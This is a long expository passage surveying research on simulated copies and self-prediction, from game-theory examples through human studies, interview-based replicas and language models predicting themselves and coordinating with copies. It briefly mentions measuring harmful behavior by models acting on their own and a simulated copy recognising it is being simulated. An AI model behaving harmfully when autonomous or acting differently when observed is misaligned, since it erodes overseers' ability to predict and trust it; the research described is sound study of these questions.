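Simulation can even help the simulated player at the simulator's expense. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives an example in which the simulated player earns one point more by playing Left than by playing Right, whatever the other player does. Without simulation, she plays Left, and the other player's best reply gives him 2 points and her 1. If he is going to simulate her first, she can play Right instead, and his best reply then gives him 1 point and her 2.

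According to *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), if both players simulate their interaction together, and can do so again within each simulation, the game is equivalent to a repeated version of itself. Repeated play can lead to good or bad outcomes, but the paper argues that players would probably gain in practice, because each would have to agree to the simulation.

Both players can also lose from simulation when the original needs privacy. In another example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, two people can start a business worth 100 to each. One then protects her share with a four-letter password. Her partner could steal it by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess sends him to jail, so he doesn't try. If he could cheaply simulate her choosing the password, he would steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to start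 the business, leaving both worse off. If her copy could recognize the simulation and reliably refused to give the password, she could safely go into business with him, and he would be better off too.

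## How accurate are self-simulations and simulated copies in practice?

Researchers have tested several rough kinds of copy, although nobody can yet scan a person and run their mind on a computer. People predict behavior by imagining themselves in a situation. A person who answers the same question twice serves as a rough copy of their earlier self. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can imitate a particular person, and anyone can run the same model many times and compare its answers.

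### People who use their own minds as a model

According to *simulation theory*, people predict others by imagining themselves in the other person's situation, deciding what they would do, and expecting the other person to do the same. Someone who predicts this way acts as an imperfect copy of the other person and gives their own best answer.

The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that people make predictions from beliefs about how minds work, rather than by running their own decision-making. If so, people will miss any quirk of decision-making that those beliefs leave out. If people do run their own decision-making, its quirks should show up in their predictions, even quirks they have never heard of.

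Stich and Nichols pointed to a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar, letting some choose their ticket and giving the others one. When asked later how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Nichols, Stich and colleagues asked other people to predict these prices, and those people didn't foresee the gap.

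Simulation theorists can reply that the predictors had only imagined a ticket, while Langer's workers held one. Sound reasoning from the wrong facts will give a wrong prediction, so the error may come from a difference in knowledge rather than a bias in the copy. The people who predicted no gap may also have been right, because Anton Kühberger and colleagues repeatedly tried to reproduce Langer's gap in the 1990s and failed.

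### Pretending not to know the answer

A copy that knows more than its original has to work out what it would have said without the extra knowledge. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested how well people do this. They had 500 people play Battleship, in which players search a grid for hidden ships, and 501 play Hangman, in which they guess a hidden word letter by letter. Each person played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen and they earned a bonus for playing as if they couldn't see it.

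Players who knew the answers were good at playing as if they didn't. In Battleship, they needed 16.1 clicks to finish a pretend game and 15.9 to finish an ordinary one, excluding 20 players who went straight to the ships. In Hangman, they slightly exaggerated their ignorance, guessing 2.8 wrong letters per word instead of 1.9. But they knew which words would have given them trouble, as ranking the words by number of wrong guesses gave almost the same order in pretend and real games (a correlation of 0.97). Other players who watched replays could not tell pretend games from real ones and were right 51 per cent of the time.

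The pretenders did much worse when the true answer was unusual. Some players had to continue a game of Hangman in which the clue was "a fruit" and the board showed _A_A_A. Of those who didn't know the word, 90 per cent guessed B or N, the missing letters of BANANA. Pretenders who had been told that the word was BANANA chose one of these letters 78 per cent of the time, but those who had been told that it was PAPAYA did so only 29 per cent of the time.

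Many in the PAPAYA group knew to avoid P, because few people would think of a papaya. But they didn't realize that a banana would have come to mind at once, and they often named a letter that fits neither fruit. A copy that decides not to answer "Canberra" has the same difficulty choosing another answer.

Unlike the human judges, a statistical classifier could tell pretend games from real ones. Using three simple features of each game, such as the typical time per move, it identified pretend games with 72 per cent accuracy in Battleship and 60 per cent in Hangman. Pretenders exaggerated the difference in timing between hits and misses. Real Battleship players took about a tenth of a second longer over a miss than over a hit, while pretenders took about three-tenths longer. The number of misses also varied much less between pretend games, with a standard deviation of 1.6 against 2.6 in real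 games.

Mazor and colleagues conclude that people simulate a simplified model of their minds rather than the mind itself, a position between simulation theory and its critics' view. A predictor could trust such a copy on the average length of a game, but would badly underestimate how often the original has very lucky or unlucky games.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated guesses are a cleaner test of noise, because the person and the question stay the same. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked without warning for a second guess, half the people immediately and half three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error by about 6.5 per cent for an immediate second guess and 16 per cent for a delayed one.

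These figures show roughly how much of a person's error is random. If *B* is the part of the squared error that recurs in every guess and *N* is the part that changes from one guess to the next, one guess has an error of *B* + *N* and the average of two has an error of *B* + *N*/2. A reduction of 6.5 per cent therefore means that *N* is about 13 per cent of the total, and a reduction of 16 per cent means that it is about 32 per cent. Even after three weeks, about two-thirds of the error recurred in every guess, and averaging more guesses would not remove it.

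Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem confirmed this on a much larger scale in 2018, using 1.2 million guesses from three competitions run by a casino. Averaging a person's guesses improved accuracy, and the improvement was larger when time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people.

As with the copies that voted on yes-or-no questions, this is good for a gambler who wants to predict the contestant but bad for one who wants the truth.

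Philippe van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić (2022) asked people for an estimate, and then for a second one from the perspective of someone they often disagreed with. In five experiments with 6,425 people, averaging the two gave more accurate estimates than averaging two ordinary guesses. The second estimate helped because its errors differed from those of the first, but that difference would make it a worse forecast of what the same person would say next time.

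### Replicas made from interviews

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) made replicas of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict how that person would answer other questions. The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. The replicas gave the person's actual answer about 69 per cent of the time.

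When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only about 81 per cent of the time. Even an excellent replica will sometimes look wrong if the person it copies wavers between "agree" and "strongly agree". Park and colleagues therefore divided the replicas' accuracy of 69 per cent by 81 per cent, and reported that the replicas were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

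Dividing by the original's own consistency is a sensible way to allow for noise in their answers, but 100 per cent isn't the upper limit. Suppose a woman answers at random, saying "agree" 80 per cent of the time and "disagree" otherwise. She will match her earlier answer 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A replica that always says "agree" will match her 80 per cent of the time, so it will score 118 per cent (80/68). The second survey also can't show whether people answered carelessly or changed their minds.

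The replicas' main shortcoming was a lack of knowledge, because two hours of conversation leave out most of a person's life. Still, the interview added 14 points, as replicas given only demographic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71 per cent on the same scale. The interview-based replicas were weaker at predicting behavior in economic games, where they scored 66 per cent.

Simulated copies did worse in a later test. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) made "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from a large set of each person's earlier answers. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people would differ from one another but did little to help them predict anyone's exact answers.

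A correlation of 0.2 is compatible with an accuracy of 85 per cent because they measure different things. If nine people in ten say "yes" to a question, a replica that says "yes" for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time, but it can't be used to predict who will say "no". A gambler who bets on one contestant needs to know how she differs from other people, so the correlation is more relevant to him.

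The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, like the pretenders' games of Battleship. Because the direction of this bias is known, a predictor can correct for it when estimating the spread of opinion in a group. Knowing this helps less when predicting one person, because it doesn't show in which direction she is unusual.

None of these replicas is quite a copy in the gambler's sense. The language model doesn't share the person's mind, so it has to guess what the person would say, as a biographer would. "Give your own best answer" would therefore be bad advice for it.

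### The replica that was too faithful

A replica can also match its original too closely, or at least match the wrong period of the original's life. *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a model of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on minds and machines. Schwitzgebel and three colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and asked 25 experts on his work to pick out his answer from the five.

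The experts picked Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. They did no better than guessing on the question of whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose an answer from the model, that some existing robots already had beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's answer, that smart machines don't have beliefs because they can't act on them.

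Schwitzgebel defends the experts, arguing that the model gave the answer that best fitted Dennett's work as a whole, though not his latest views. For most of his career, Dennett had argued that anything has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as though it did, and he explicitly included chess computers. He became much more skeptical about AI late in life, but only a small part of his writing reflects that change.

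This tests the effect of different knowledge, although it looks like a test of bias. Dennett had seen and thought about things that played little part in the model's training, and they shifted his views in a consistent direction. The obvious correction is to give his recent writing more weight. Schwitzgebel thinks this should be possible but warns that relying too heavily on a small body of text could make the replica's answers strange or unstable.

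The robot question also shows why a replica's purpose matters. The replica's answer would serve a student who wants to know what Dennett's books imply about robots better than Dennett's own answer would. But it would have misled someone trying to predict what Dennett would say that afternoon, as it misled most of the experts.

### Can a language model predict itself?

A language model can be copied exactly, but the copy may still be unable to predict its own answer without first writing it down. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) tested this by asking models how they would respond to a prompt, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" or "Would you have chosen the more wealth-seeking option?" It checked each prediction by giving the same model the original prompt in a separate conversation.

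The models were poor at predicting their own behavior at first. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, was right 32.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common response to that type of question. After it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new kinds of task rose to 49.4 per cent. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, improved from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

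The training examples alone might explain this gain, so the researchers gave the same examples to a different model. GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent for GPT-4o predicting itself. Training on more examples barely improved the models' predictions of each other. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an observer of its behavior lacks. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

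They also tested what happens when the original changes. They altered GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on 1,000 answers from another company's model, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 per cent. This is a rare test of bias, and the self-predictions partly reflected the bias even though nobody had told the model about it. The result was weaker for Llama, whose predictions still matched its old behavior more closely on two of the five types of question.

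A common objection is that none of this requires self-knowledge. If a model is asked for the third letter of the country it would name after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", it can work out the country and read off the letter, just as if it had been asked to name the next country. Binder and colleagues suspect that something like this happens. It would explain why the models failed at predictions that required working out a long answer first, such as naming the main character in a story they would write.

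The objection matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether models can introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, treats privileged access and "second-order computation" (monitoring one's own processing) as separate conditions. A model that works out its answer and reads off a letter could have privileged access without monitoring its own processing. But the objection matters much less to the gambler, because a copy with random errors should predict the contestant by answering her question.

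### Later tests of self-prediction

Later studies disagree about whether a model has any advantage in predicting itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained each to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers or the other model's. Training helped a great deal, but each model judged claims about the other as well as the other model did.

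*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar without such training. It asked models how often they would behave in certain ways and compared their replies with their measured behavior. Given only a description of the behavior, models predicted themselves with almost no accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Showing a model its own record raised the correlation to 0.19, so the useful information was in the record, but another model that read the same record reached 0.28.

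*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict its behavior. The model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models always came from a different family, so an explanation from a closely related model might have helped just as much.

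*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research which found that models predict each other better the more similar they are. Models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would lead one to expect. If that is right, a slightly damaged copy should be only a little less accurate at predicting its original than an exact copy would be.

An agent can also sometimes learn its own biases. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes experiments in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly selected preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation how much weight they gave to each feature. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights, so an accurate report had to come from the training. The review points out that a model might have stored a fact about its preferences during training without observing its own choices, but a stored fact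 would be enough to correct a forecast.

An earlier problem concerned a model's expectations of its own later moves. Raymond Douglas and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained only to predict other agents' actions can be too cautious when it acts for itself. Suppose it has learned chess from players of mixed ability. It may avoid a strong attack that needs five precise moves because those players usually spoiled such attacks, and it chooses as if one of them would be playing its next moves. The researchers also showed that training the model on its own actions removes this bias, and developers now routinely train language models on their own output.

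### Copies of one model in games

Two runs of a model can't communicate, so they are well suited to the games where a copy and its original have to think about each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told models that they were playing a one-off game against a copy of themselves. In most types of two-player game, the models scored higher than they would have in a standard equilibrium. They did best when success meant choosing the same action. Some openly available models did worse than the equilibrium when success meant choosing different actions, or when the two players preferred to match on different options. Teams of copies were much less reliable, and larger models weren't consistently better than small ones.

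Matching pennies can measure how predictable such copies are. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played versions of the game with increasingly lopsided payoffs. In equilibrium, the first player chooses each side half the time, so two independent runs of a model in that role should make the same choice half the time. When the models reasoned before choosing but had no randomizing device, runs of the same model matched at least 83 per cent of the time in every version, with one exception. Claude Haiku 5.5's runs matched 97 per cent of the time in two versions and 90 per cent in the third.

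A gambler who could run a second copy of such a player would have little need to reason about how it plays. At 97 per cent agreement, with £1 at stake on each game, he would win an average of 94p. To defend itself, the player, like the contestant, needs a source of randomness that the copy can't reproduce. When the researchers supplied a randomizer, agreement fell to about half for Haiku and two other models. A fourth model, Gemma 4, still agreed with itself more than 90 per cent of the time in the two more lopsided versions.

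These agreement rates measure noise, because the model and the prompt are the same each time. They are weak evidence of how well a copy would match the original if it had lost some of the original's knowledge or saw a different prompt.

### Answering compared with predicting

Most of these studies measure how accurate a copy or a self-prediction is. To find out how a copy should reply, researchers would have to give it the same questions under two instructions, "answer this" and "predict what the original will say", and compare the results. Few experiments have made even a roughly similar comparison.

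An early hint comes from research on people. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that people predicting others' opinions would often have been more accurate if they had given more weight to their own. They were right to expect some differences between themselves and others, but they overestimated them.

The experiment by Binder and colleagues allows a more extreme comparison, although they didn't design it for this purpose. They recorded each model's behavior at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes nearly all the randomness from its answers. A predictor who gave the model the original prompt again would get nearly the same answer every time and could read the second letter directly from it. The models' predictions about themselves were right less than half the time, even after training. With an exact copy and hardly any noise, asking for the answer is far more accurate than asking for a prediction.

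A copy's honest behavior is a good forecast only if the copy faces nearly the same situation as the original, so its advantage can vanish if the copy gets a different question. *Strangers to Themselves* tried predicting models' behavior by watching them in similar, newly written scenarios. This was the most expensive method, but its correlation with the behavior in question was only 0.14, compared with 0.24 for asking the models to predict their own behavior on the exact test questions. Watching did much better in one area, harmful behavior by models acting on their own, where the correlation was 0.56.

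*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison the copy needs. The study gave 16 language models 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a color", under three instructions. The first only asked for an answer, the second promised a reward for matching another language model's answer, and the third promised a reward for differing from it. The researchers ran each model 50 times per question and instruction and calculated how often two runs of the same model agreed. They also tested 301 people, who were paired with other people.

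| | Just answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Average of 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 81% | 32% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Trying to match helped on average, but not for the models that already agreed with themselves most often. All 12 models that agreed with themselves on 68 per cent of answers or fewer did better when they tried to match. Of the four that started higher, none improved and three did worse. Claude 4 Sonnet gave almost the same answer every time when it wasn't trying to match. When it tried, it considered more possible answers and agreed with itself less often.

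Part of this pattern may be chance, because a model that is already close to perfect agreement has more room to fall than to rise. Still, the pattern fits the example with the foxglove and the rose. Looking for an obvious answer helps when two players' first thoughts often differ, but it is a needless risk when they nearly always coincide. Also, only the instruction to match told the models to think thoroughly, so some of the change may be due to longer thought rather than to the incentive.

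Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy made them write more about finding an option that stood out to both, but it raised their agreement by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Lowering the temperature, which makes the models' outputs less random, raised agreement under all three instructions.

The models were much worse than people at giving different answers, which is what the two copies searching for the ring had to do. Their agreement fell to 12 per cent when they first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. They could have varied their answers more, but they usually looked for an obscure option, and two copies tend to find the same one.

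Other experiments found less benefit from trying to match. Binder and colleagues ran a test from OpenAI that measures how much more often copies of a model agree when instructed to coordinate. GPT-4o scored −0.05, meaning its copies agreed slightly less often with the instruction than without it. Training in self-prediction raised the score only to zero.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction even closer to the copy's task. It used the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants had to pick an option, some to guess what another participant would choose, and some to coordinate. The figures below show how often two answers to the same instruction agreed, as a multiple of the rate for random choice. Each model family pools two or three related models,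 so its members are similar but not identical.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam questions | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, Amsterdam questions | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham questions | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham questions | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

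People agreed much more when they tried to coordinate. On a question about prizes, people who guessed or coordinated overwhelmingly said "win money". The models gained less from coordinating, and the Llama models agreed less often when they guessed than when they simply picked. A larger group of models, which included both families, scored 2.8 when picking, 1.89 when guessing and 2.71 when coordinating. Giving one model more time to reason didn't help. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on a shuffled list.

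However, all of these experiments change the instruction for both players at once, so they show what happens when the contestant and the copy both try to match. In the original quiz, the contestant just answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models for a positive number, 78.8 per cent of the answers were "1" if the models were trying to match, but only 5.8 per cent were if they were simply answering. A copy that said "1" because it stands out would often match a player with the same idea, but it would match an original who had merely been asked for a number only about one time in 17, judging by the models as a group.

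Aharon and colleagues collected both guesses and ordinary picks from the same models, as Bardsley and colleagues did from people in the same two cities. But the agreement rates compare guesses only with other guesses and picks only with other picks, so they don't measure how often a copy's guess matches its original's ordinary pick. Comparing each model's guesses with its own picks would show whether it predicts itself better by guessing or by simply picking, and the recorded answers should be enough for this.
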